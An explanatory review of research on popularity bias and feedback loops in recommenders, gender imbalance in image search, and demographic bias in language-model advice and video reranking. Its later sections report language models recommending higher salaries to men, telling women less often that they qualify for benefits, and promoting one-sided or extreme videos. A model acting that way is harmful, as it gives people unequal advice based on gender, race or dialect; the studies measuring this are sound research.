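Researchers say a recommender has popularity bias when it shows popular items more often than users' tastes warrant. Popularity alone is not bias, since some songs appeal to more people than others. In *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024) reviewed 123 papers and found that most treated a focus on popular items as a problem in itself, without examining when it does harm. But recommending bestsellers is sensible when the system knows nothing about a new user.

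### Simulated users who grow more alike

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) ran the best-known simulation of the loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They created communities of 100 artificial users with fixed tastes and added ten new items every round. Four of their six recommenders were simple versions of real ones, based on overall popularity, item features, friends' choices or the choices of similar users. The fifth recommended items at random, and the sixth, as an ideal, used each user's true tastes.

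In each round, every user chose the item with the highest value of

appeal × n^−0.8

where n is the item's place in the list. An item in tenth place therefore had to be about six times as appealing as the first item for the user to choose it.

The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and measured the overlap in their choices with the Jaccard index. People with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so the researchers then subtracted the overlap that the same pair would have had with ideal recommendations. The remainder is homogenisation, the extent to which the recommender made their choices more alike than their tastes justified.

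When the researchers trained each recommender only once, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When they retrained the recommenders every round for 90 rounds, all four realistic recommenders made users too similar, and the similarity kept growing without making users better off. The users who got the least value from their choices had generally become most like their neighbours. Randomly paired users also became more alike, most of all under the popularity recommender. This differs from a filter bubble, which would separate people with different tastes.

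*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) started from about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers. In each of 20 rounds, the simulation recommended a list of films to every user, added a simulated choice from that list to the user's record, and retrained the recommender on the enlarged data.

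Their formula for the loop is a weighted average. If the data contain D ratings, users add K more, and the recommended films are more popular than those already in the data by θ percentage points, average popularity rises by

K · θ / (D + K)

For example, suppose a film's popularity is the share of users who have rated it, and this averages 20% across the ratings in the data and 30% across recommended films. If users add 10 ratings of recommended films for every 100 ratings in the data, the average rises by 10 × 10/110, or 0.9 percentage points. The next recommendations start from that higher average. The formula assumes that recommended films are always more popular on average than those in the existing data, so it describes how the bias accumulates but not why it exists.

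The team tested three recommenders: one that suggested the most popular unseen films, one that copied similar users, and one that learned to rank films from past choices. With all three, the recommended films became more popular from round to round. Diversity also fell, as fewer of the catalogue's films appeared in anyone's list.

Women made up 28% of users and supplied 25% of the ratings. Over the 20 rounds, the mix of genres in their records moved further from its starting point than men's did. It also moved towards the original average for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings. A recommender trained on these records would therefore become worse at identifying what the women had originally liked.

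### What the simulations assume about users

In Mansoury and colleagues' simulation, a film's chance of being chosen depended only on its place in the list. A woman who disliked war films was as likely to accept one at the top of the list as a woman who loved them. The recommender could therefore fill her record with films she would have refused in real life, so some drift was inevitable. The simulation supports the claim that the loop affects a minority more than the majority, but it is weaker evidence of how large the effect is.

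The users in Chaney and colleagues' study considered their own tastes, but they had to choose exactly one item every round and could not leave. They also knew, on average, 98% of an item's value before choosing it, so the recommenders had little chance to provide their main benefit, which is introducing people to things they would like but don't know about. But the researchers also assumed that a varied collection was worth no more than a repetitive one, which probably made the harm look smaller.

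In *Quantifying the Effects of Recommendation Systems*, Chong and Abeliuk (2020) used real ratings of 100 jokes from the website Jester instead of invented tastes. They started with 500 users and gave about 4,000 others one recommendation each. In one version, they added the newcomers' real ratings to the training data after every 100 recommendations. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if the system recommends every joke equally often and approaches 1 if it recommends only a few. Recommendations were most concentrated when the system favoured jokes with high average ratings and retrained as it went. However, each person received only one recommendation, so the experiment couldn't show how anyone's own record changed over time.

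### People with unusual tastes

Studies of real ratings can show who gets poorly matched recommendations without assuming how people will respond to them. Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues (2019) also used the MovieLens data in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*. They counted the most-rated 20% of films as popular and grouped users by the share of their rated films that were popular. The "niche" fifth of users had mostly rated less popular films, while over 85% of the films rated by the "blockbuster" fifth were popular.

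The researchers trained four standard recommenders on 80% of the ratings and produced ten suggestions per user. They measured the distortion for each group as

ΔGAP = (average popularity of recommended films − average popularity of rated films) / average popularity of rated films

A value of 0 means that the recommendations are as popular as the films the group has rated. All four recommenders suggested films that were more popular than those each group had rated. The distortion was largest for niche users, whose recommendations were almost entirely popular films. SVD++ came closer than the other three to matching people's rating histories, so the size of the problem depends on the choice of algorithm.

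ΔGAP is likely to be large for niche users even when everyone gets the same recommendations. Suppose the films that niche users rated have an average popularity of 10%, those that blockbuster users rated have 20%, and everyone gets a list with an average of 30%. ΔGAP is then 2 for the niche users and 0.5 for the blockbuster users. This mismatch is real, but ΔGAP doesn't measure how much anyone minded it. In the study, the niche users had also rated more films than the others, and Abdollahpouri and colleagues note that heavy users eventually run out of popular films to rate. Some of the niche users may therefore have had ordinary tastes but watched a lot of films.

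A similar study of books, *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022), found that most algorithms were less accurate for readers with niche or varied tastes. Unpopular books made up at least 20% of the records of about 83% of the readers, so an interest in them was normal. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) found that even blockbuster fans got recommendations that didn't match the level of popularity they preferred, though niche users were served worst.

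### Accuracy by age and sex

High average accuracy can hide poor results for a small group. In *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (2018), Michael Ekstrand and colleagues compared how accurate recommendations were for different groups of users, using film data from MovieLens and music data from Last.fm, a service that records what people listen to. They found differences between men and women in both datasets and between age groups in one.

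Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, reproduced these results. They hid 20% of each person's films or artists and checked how high the hidden items ranked in the recommendations. Accuracy was lower for women than for men and fell steadily with age. It was higher for people from countries with more users in the data, but did not rise with a country's wealth. The gap between the sexes was less robust than the other findings, and for music it was significant on only one of three accuracy measures.

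People's usage of the service predicted recommendation accuracy better than their age, sex or country did. Among Last.fm users aged 34 or over, 24% were in the lowest of seven usage groups and 9% in the highest, compared with 11% and 17% of those aged 18 or under. The algorithm may therefore have served older people worse because it had less data on them, rather than because of age itself.

Neophytou and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the system fair. If poor recommendations lead older people to use the service less, it will have even less data on them and its recommendations will get worse. They did not follow users over time, so they did not test this second loop, though it is plausible. Predicting choices hidden from the system is also an imperfect test of quality, because suggesting something the person would have loved but hadn't found doesn't count as a success.

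Chaney and colleagues note that MovieLens users were already getting recommendations from the site when they rated films. A test on such data favours algorithms similar to the one that helped produce it.

### Unfairness to creators

The two equally good songs in the first example show why researchers separate unfairness to users from unfairness to creators. When the service favoured one song, the musician in second place lost out, but listeners did not, because they would have enjoyed the other song just as much. Listeners lost out only when the second song was better.

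Mansoury (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems*, distinguishes between two groups on platforms in general: users, who need recommendations that suit them, and suppliers such as musicians, film producers and app developers, who need a fair chance to be seen. He measures that chance by exposure. If a system recommends an item to two users out of 100, the item's exposure is 2%. Other researchers also give more weight to places near the top of the list, which more people notice.

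The two kinds of unfairness can also occur together. *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops* (Lesota, Geiger and Walder, 2024) simulated the loop with Last.fm data and found that most recommenders reduced the share of music by artists from the listener's own country. The long-term effect was greatest for listeners in countries with few users, such as Finland. A Finnish band would lose an audience, and Finnish listeners would hear less of the local music they had been choosing.

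### Women in music recommendations

In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) tested a widely used recommender on two Last.fm datasets, counting only solo artists whose gender they could look up. In the larger dataset, women made up 25.4% of the artists recommended and 25.3% of the artists users had listened to. By this measure, the recommender reproduced the existing imbalance without making it worse.

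The order of the recommendations looked less equal. On average, 6.8 men came before the first woman, but only 0.6 women came before the first man. If women made up a quarter of a randomly ordered list, an average of only three men would come before the first woman. The gap was larger for individual tracks, with an average of 24.9 men's tracks before the first woman's and 4.7 women's tracks before the first man's, even though women's share of the recommended tracks was slightly above their share of listening.

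These averages don't show that the algorithm ranked a woman below an equally suitable man. Suppose half of listeners get lists with 40% women and the other half get lists with 10%, both in random order. Women then make up a quarter of all recommendations, but the average number of men before the first woman is 1.5 for the first half and 9 for the second, or 5.25 overall. The track results suggest some clustering of this kind, because both figures are well above what a random order would give. Even so, women had little exposure near the top of many people's lists.

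Ferraro and colleagues also interviewed nine musicians, seven of them men. The musicians mostly opposed steering listeners towards particular genres but agreed that platforms should promote women, and some wanted the change to be gradual. The researchers therefore simulated a remedy that moved every man down a fixed number of places in users' lists. They retrained the recommender 20 times, each time assuming that users had listened to all of their top ten artists.

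Moving men down seven places gave men and women similar exposure in the long run and raised women's share of recommendations to almost two percentage points above their share of past listening, but accuracy fell by 4.9%. Moving men down 20 places raised women's share to more than six points above, but accuracy fell by 15%. Over time the recommender needed fewer corrections, because training on the simulated listening led it to recommend more women.

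That last result depends on listeners playing whatever they get. If real listeners skipped the added songs, the recommender would learn much less from them, or might learn to avoid them. A follow-up study, *Strategies for Mitigating Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (Bauer and Ferraro, 2023), tested other remedies, such as moving the highest-ranked woman to first place or alternating women and men. Each remedy improved women's exposure immediately, but the improvement did not grow over 20 rounds, and the study concluded that none of the remedies broke the loop in this respect. A platform that adopted one might have to apply it indefinitely.

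### Results from Spotify

Streaming records show what people played, so they avoid the simulations' assumptions. Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer analysed 30 days of Spotify listening from April 2020 in *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming* (2020). Two of the three researchers worked for the company. Women and mixed-gender groups accounted for 21.75% of the streams that listeners chose themselves and 23.55% of those that Spotify recommended, so recommendations slightly reduced the imbalance.

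The recommended streams included some from playlists made by human editors, who may have featured women deliberately. *Spotify Listening Patterns by Gender*, an undated page of figures on a personal website, lists editors' playlists separately from Discover Weekly, a personalised playlist. In its figures, women and mixed groups received 23.1% of streams when people chose for themselves, 23.2% from editors' playlists and 19.7% from Discover Weekly. If those figures are right, the algorithm made the imbalance worse, while the editors roughly matched listeners' own choices. The page is much weaker evidence than the company study, but it shows why an average over all recommendations can mislead.

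Epps-Darling and colleagues also studied 200,000 American subscribers over 28 days in 2018 and found that people whose recommended playlists contained more women also chose more women themselves. A feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could a recommender that correctly detected an existing taste for women's music. Genre matters too, because a recommender that gave rap fans more rap would show them few women. Male-only acts had 95% of rap and hip-hop streams, while about 40% of pop performers were women or groups with at least one woman.

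*Tracking Gendered Streams* used bots registered on Spotify as men and women and found no strong sign that Spotify gave them different taste profiles. Men were heavily over-represented among the artists recommended to both groups.

### Wider choices for each person, narrower choices overall

Recommenders can broaden what each person consumes while concentrating the group's overall consumption on a few popular items. Suppose ten readers have each read two obscure books that no one else in the group has read. A recommender then leads all ten to read the same three bestsellers. Each person has now read five books instead of two, but the three bestsellers account for 60% of the group's total reading.

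Klimashevskaia and colleagues describe a similar result from Lee and Hosanagar's field test at a North American online retailer. Recommendations increased sales of niche products but increased sales of popular ones more, so the diversity of total sales fell. For example, if niche sales rise from 40 to 50 and popular sales from 60 to 90, niche sellers earn more, but their share of sales drops from 40% to 36%. This harms them if they need a place in the rankings rather than sales.

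The *Washington Post* experiment with AI search found the same combination for news, at least if the AI answers count as reading. Each reader's topics became more varied, but readers also had more in common. Individual choice can therefore widen while people's choices become more alike, so a study that measures only one of these effects can't rule out the other.

Two rules in X's published code could have opposite effects on popular accounts. The penalty for further posts by the same author limits how much of one person's feed a popular account can fill, while the penalty for accounts the user doesn't follow favours creators who already have followers. The code doesn't show which effect is larger, because that depends on the trained model and on what people click. Field tests could measure this, but Klimashevskaia and colleagues found that such tests were very rare in research on popularity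 bias.

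## Gender and race in image search and language-model recommendations

A search for "CEO" with no account or search history can still return mostly pictures of men, because the search engine has learned from the pictures other people put online, the words they wrote beside them and the results they clicked. A language model given only their names can likewise suggest a lower salary to Ana than to Ben, because it has learned what people tend to write about women and men. Both stereotypes come from other people's data, but only the salary suggestion is personalised, because it is triggered by a detail about the user.

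### How stereotypes get into the results

The researcher Douglas Guilbeault explains in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article that image search adapts to its users. If people click on pictures of female nurses or male bankers, similar pictures are more likely to appear in later searches. The same kind of feedback loop favours popular songs.

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) asked participants to choose a picture to illustrate an occupation. Participants were more likely to choose a picture of someone whose gender matched the majority in that job, even after the researchers adjusted for how professional or attractive the person looked.

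Language models learn from text and then from people's ratings of their answers. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tested the effect of biased ratings by adding increasing amounts of gender bias to the ratings used to train a model that recommends jobs. The recommendations became much more stereotyped. They changed little when the training scored answers only against a fixed list of criteria, none of which could favour a particular gender. The experiment shows that biased ratings can produce biased recommendations, but it does not show how biased real ratings are.

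### A measure of exaggeration

If 27% of chief executives are women and 27% of the pictures show women, the search engine reflects an inequality without adding to it. The simplest measure of misrepresentation is

gap = share of women shown − share of women in the occupation

The University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015) reported that women made up 11% of the people in Google's image search results for chief executives, compared with 27% of American chief executives.

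A negative gap means that women are under-represented, but not necessarily that the results exaggerate a stereotype. For that, the results have to be further from an even split than the occupation is:

exaggeration = |share shown − 50%| − |share in the occupation − 50%|

The table adds two invented results for nurses.

| Search | Women in the job | Women shown | Gap | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
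| Chief executive | 27% | 11% | −16 | +16 |
| Nurse, first result | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Nurse, second result | 90% | 80% | −10 | −10 |

The second nurse result under-represents women but softens the stereotype.

### Occupations in image search

Kay and colleagues collected the top 100 Google images for each of 45 occupations in July 2013 and compared them with American employment statistics. In an occupation where half the workers were women, they would expect about 45% of the pictures to show women (95% confidence interval 39% to 48%). They also found weaker evidence that the results exaggerated stereotypes (p = 0.06). Both effects lower the share of women shown in male-dominated jobs, but they roughly cancel out in female-dominated jobs. The pictures also differed in quality. For example, many of the women in the construction worker results were sexualised models rather than builders.

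*An Image of Society* (Metaxa, Gan and colleagues, 2021) compared image search results for occupations with the 2020 workforce. It estimated that women make up 42% of the people shown for an occupation that is half female, and found that people of colour were also under-represented.

Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) found men over-represented in most of the jobs it examined. According to HR Dive, one gender held at least 80% of the positions in 38% of the jobs but dominated only 21% of the image searches. Google's results could therefore show too few women overall and still make many jobs look more mixed than they are.

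In the much larger study *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) analysed 349,500 Google images of 3,495 occupations and social roles. They scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). Across the 685 occupations they could match to official statistics, the average score was 0.08 in the workforce and 0.15 in the images. This means women held about 46% of positions in the average occupation and appeared in 42.5% of its pictures, a gap of only about 3.5 points.

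They also measured how often each category's name appeared near words for men or women in online news. Across the 2,986 categories they could compare, the average lean towards men was 0.03 in text and 0.14 in images. This comparison is less direct because the text measure uses closeness between words rather than a share of people, and the researchers had to rescale it. But a text can leave out a doctor's gender, while a photograph usually shows it.

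These studies can't show whether Google's ranking or the supply of pictures on the web caused the gaps. They also depend on queries that researchers chose. As *Perceptions in Pixels* points out, most research on such harms uses narrow categories of queries, such as occupations, so it may not represent what people search for.

### Search results and national inequality

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for the word "person" in each country's main language, using a connection in that country. They covered 37 countries in August 2021 and 52 that November. Men made up about 90% of the people shown in Hungary and Turkey, about half in Iceland and Finland, and about 30% in Belgium. Roughly half of all people are women, so a result of 90% men exaggerates any existing inequality.

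Image searches returned more men in countries that scored worse on an international index of gender inequality. The correlation was 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second, so inequality accounted for about a quarter of the variation between countries. The results were also unstable. For countries included in both rounds, the correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.60.

Google's image results for members of parliament, however, reflected women's underrepresentation on average without exaggerating it. In *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women’s Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026) searched for the members of 84 parliamentary chambers in 56 countries in August 2023. Women made up 29.2% of the people pictured in results for lower chambers, slightly more than their 26.7% share of parliamentary seats worldwide. The results did not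 differ significantly from women's real share in about half of the chambers, but showed too few women in 20 and too many in 21.

### How much of this is personalisation

Kay and colleagues studied unpersonalised search results, and Guilbeault's team used new Google accounts to avoid personalisation. Their findings concern what Google shows everyone, so turning off personalisation would not remove the bias.

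Vlasceanu and Amodio cleared the browser's history between searches but varied location and language, which count as personalisation in the broad sense. Because they changed the two together, their study can't separate the effect of being in Turkey from the effect of searching in Turkish. None of these studies tested whether a person's past clicks make the image results more stereotyped.

### From pictures to beliefs and hiring choices

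Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the share of women in an occupation, then showed them an altered page of image search results two weeks later and asked again. Replacing a page with no women by one with only women would raise the average estimate by about 7 percentage points, which is often described as a 7% shift in beliefs. People's original estimates were fairly accurate and influenced their second estimates far more than the pictures did.

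Vlasceanu and Amodio found a larger effect with little-known occupations. They showed 130 Americans mock search results for jobs such as peruker (wig-maker) and lapidary (gem-cutter). Some pages showed 90% men, as in the most unequal countries, and others showed an equal mix. Participants judged a woman more likely than a man to be in the profession 31% of the time after seeing the mostly male pages and 58% of the time after seeing the mixed ones. When choosing between a male and a female applicant, they were roughly 24 percentage points more likely to choose the woman after seeing the mixed pages.

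This is good evidence that pictures can influence a judgement when people know little else. An employer usually knows the job and sees more than a photograph of each applicant. The participants also chose immediately after seeing the pictures, and no one was hired as a result.

Rohrbach and colleagues found that people who saw nine men for every woman in a page of image results for politicians underestimated women's share of the lower house by 11 percentage points, while those who saw equal numbers were accurate on average. In a second experiment with 781 Americans, a page with few non-white politicians lowered estimates of their share by a similar amount. Google's real results were usually much less lopsided than these pages, so the everyday effect is probably smaller.

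Guilbeault's team had 423 Americans search for pictures of occupations, descriptions of occupations in the news, or, as a control, unrelated things such as apples. Those who searched for pictures then associated the occupations more strongly with one gender, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those who searched for descriptions did not differ from the control group. The participants chose which pictures to upload, so part of the effect may come from their own preference for stereotypical ones.

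### Language models that reorder recommendations

Language models can also recommend content. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on political videos but did not vary gender or race. It is still the most detailed recent test of a mechanism that could affect both, in which a model told only to match a person's interests also matches other traits correlated with those interests.

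The researchers built 9,848 sessions from the viewing histories of 97 American YouTube users, drawn from the panel used for the counterfactual bots. In each session, they gave the model summaries of ten videos the person had watched and of the 30 videos YouTube recommended next, then had it reorder the 30. In one version, they told the model only to match the person's history as closely as possible. In the other, they also told it to favour a wider range of topics and views and to rank conspiratorial or extreme videos lower.

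The main results cover right-leaning histories because there were too few left-leaning ones. Each number is the probability that a video of the named kind ranks above a randomly chosen video of another kind, so 0.5 means no preference.

| Kind of video | YouTube's order | Match the history only | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the viewer's main topics, all models | 0.51 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.54–0.55 |
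| Extreme or conspiratorial, GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Extreme or conspiratorial, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Extreme or conspiratorial, Qwen3.8 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

The models made the recommendations more relevant but more one-sided. The figure for videos that shared the viewer's politics rose from 0.50 to between 0.59 and 0.71, a standardised effect of 0.39 to 0.77. Two models also promoted extreme videos, with effects of 0.48 and 0.51. In both, the share of extreme videos in the top five, weighted towards higher ranks, rose from 20% to 35%.

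A simpler method that ranks videos by the similarity of their text had a similar effect, with 0.69 for shared politics and 0.68 for extreme videos. The problem therefore comes from matching people's histories closely, not only from language models. The safeguards removed most of the gain in relevance, but the resulting order was still at least as relevant as YouTube's.

In real histories, topic and politics are hard to separate, so the researchers also built artificial histories on a single topic. When all the candidate videos covered that topic too, every method favoured those from the same political side as the history. For strongly right-wing histories about immigration, the models gave strongly right-wing videos scores of 0.80 to 0.89, although the instructions did not mention politics.

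An AI classifier labelled the extreme content, and human reviewers judged only 62% of the videos it flagged to be extreme or conspiratorial. Nobody watched videos from the reordered lists, so the study measures exposure, not behaviour or belief. A model that ranks job vacancies by someone's work history could infer gender in the same way, but this experiment didn't test that.

### The same question with a different name

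Other researchers change only the user's apparent gender or race. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four models for advice on negotiating a job offer. The candidates had the same qualifications, experience and occupation, and only their first names and pronouns differed. Over 80,000 queries, all four models recommended higher salaries for men:

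| Model | Extra salary recommended for men |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | $1,594 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $15,915 |
| Average of all four models | $5,820 |

The models also ranked 25 things to negotiate for. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men. These differences correlated strongly (−0.71) with 500 Americans' ratings of how typical each item was of a caregiver or a breadwinner. The names were all stereotypically white, so the study can't show how race would change the advice.

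*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models rate how interested a job-seeker would be in a vacancy, and found that race affected the ratings more than gender did. When the advert used subtly exclusionary wording, the models gave Black job-seekers the lowest scores, 6.80 out of 10 for women and 6.78 for men. Scores for men and women of the same race differed by at most 0.16 points.

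These results depend heavily on the test. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled race through a name, dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. Names and earlier conversations produced little or no average difference between Black and white users, while dialect and labels often did. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the difference depended on the cue. A company's model could therefore pass an audit based on names and still give people different advice because of their dialect.

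Name-based tests have also produced conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran across hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. Asking a model to rank applicants rather than rate them changed the results about as much as changing the applicants' demographics. The large salary gaps in Born and colleagues' study are therefore strong evidence about the models and task it tested, but they don't establish a general rate of bias.

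A model can have stereotypes even when it gives different groups equal answers. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measured how several models internally represented a user's expertise. Gender, race and social class affected this representation even when the answers showed no gap. Altering the representation changed the models' answers and hiring decisions, so a hidden difference could affect users in situations that an audit didn't cover.

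### Stereotyping or useful tailoring

A company could reply that some of these differences help users. If more women than men want parental leave, advice that mentions it to women more often may be useful. Viewers who have watched conservative videos may also want more of them.

One way to test this defence is to ask questions whose right answer can't depend on the trait. Tonneau and colleagues' salary questions gave the job, location, education and experience, which left no legitimate reason for race or gender to change the answer. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that two models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for government benefits. Gender had no bearing on eligibility, so tailoring can't justify the difference.

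A model might suggest a lower salary to a woman because employers penalise women who ask for more. This is a weak defence of the salary gaps that Born and colleagues found, because the model would be passing that discrimination on to the user.

Priorities such as flexible hours are harder to judge, because they depend on what people want. Researchers could survey real job-seekers and apply the measure used for image search. If 60% of women and 45% of men preferred flexible hours to company shares, a model that recommended flexible hours at those rates would reflect the difference, while one that recommended them to 90% of women and 10% of men would exaggerate it. Born and colleagues compared the advice with stereotypes about each item, not with candidates' preferences, so their study can't show whether the advice reflects or exaggerates a real difference.

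Even advice that matches the averages would be wrong for many people, including some of the 40% of women in this example who prefer shares. A stronger test would include the user's preference in the prompt and check whether changing the name still changed the advice. If it didn't, the model had been using gender to fill in missing information, and it could ask the user instead.
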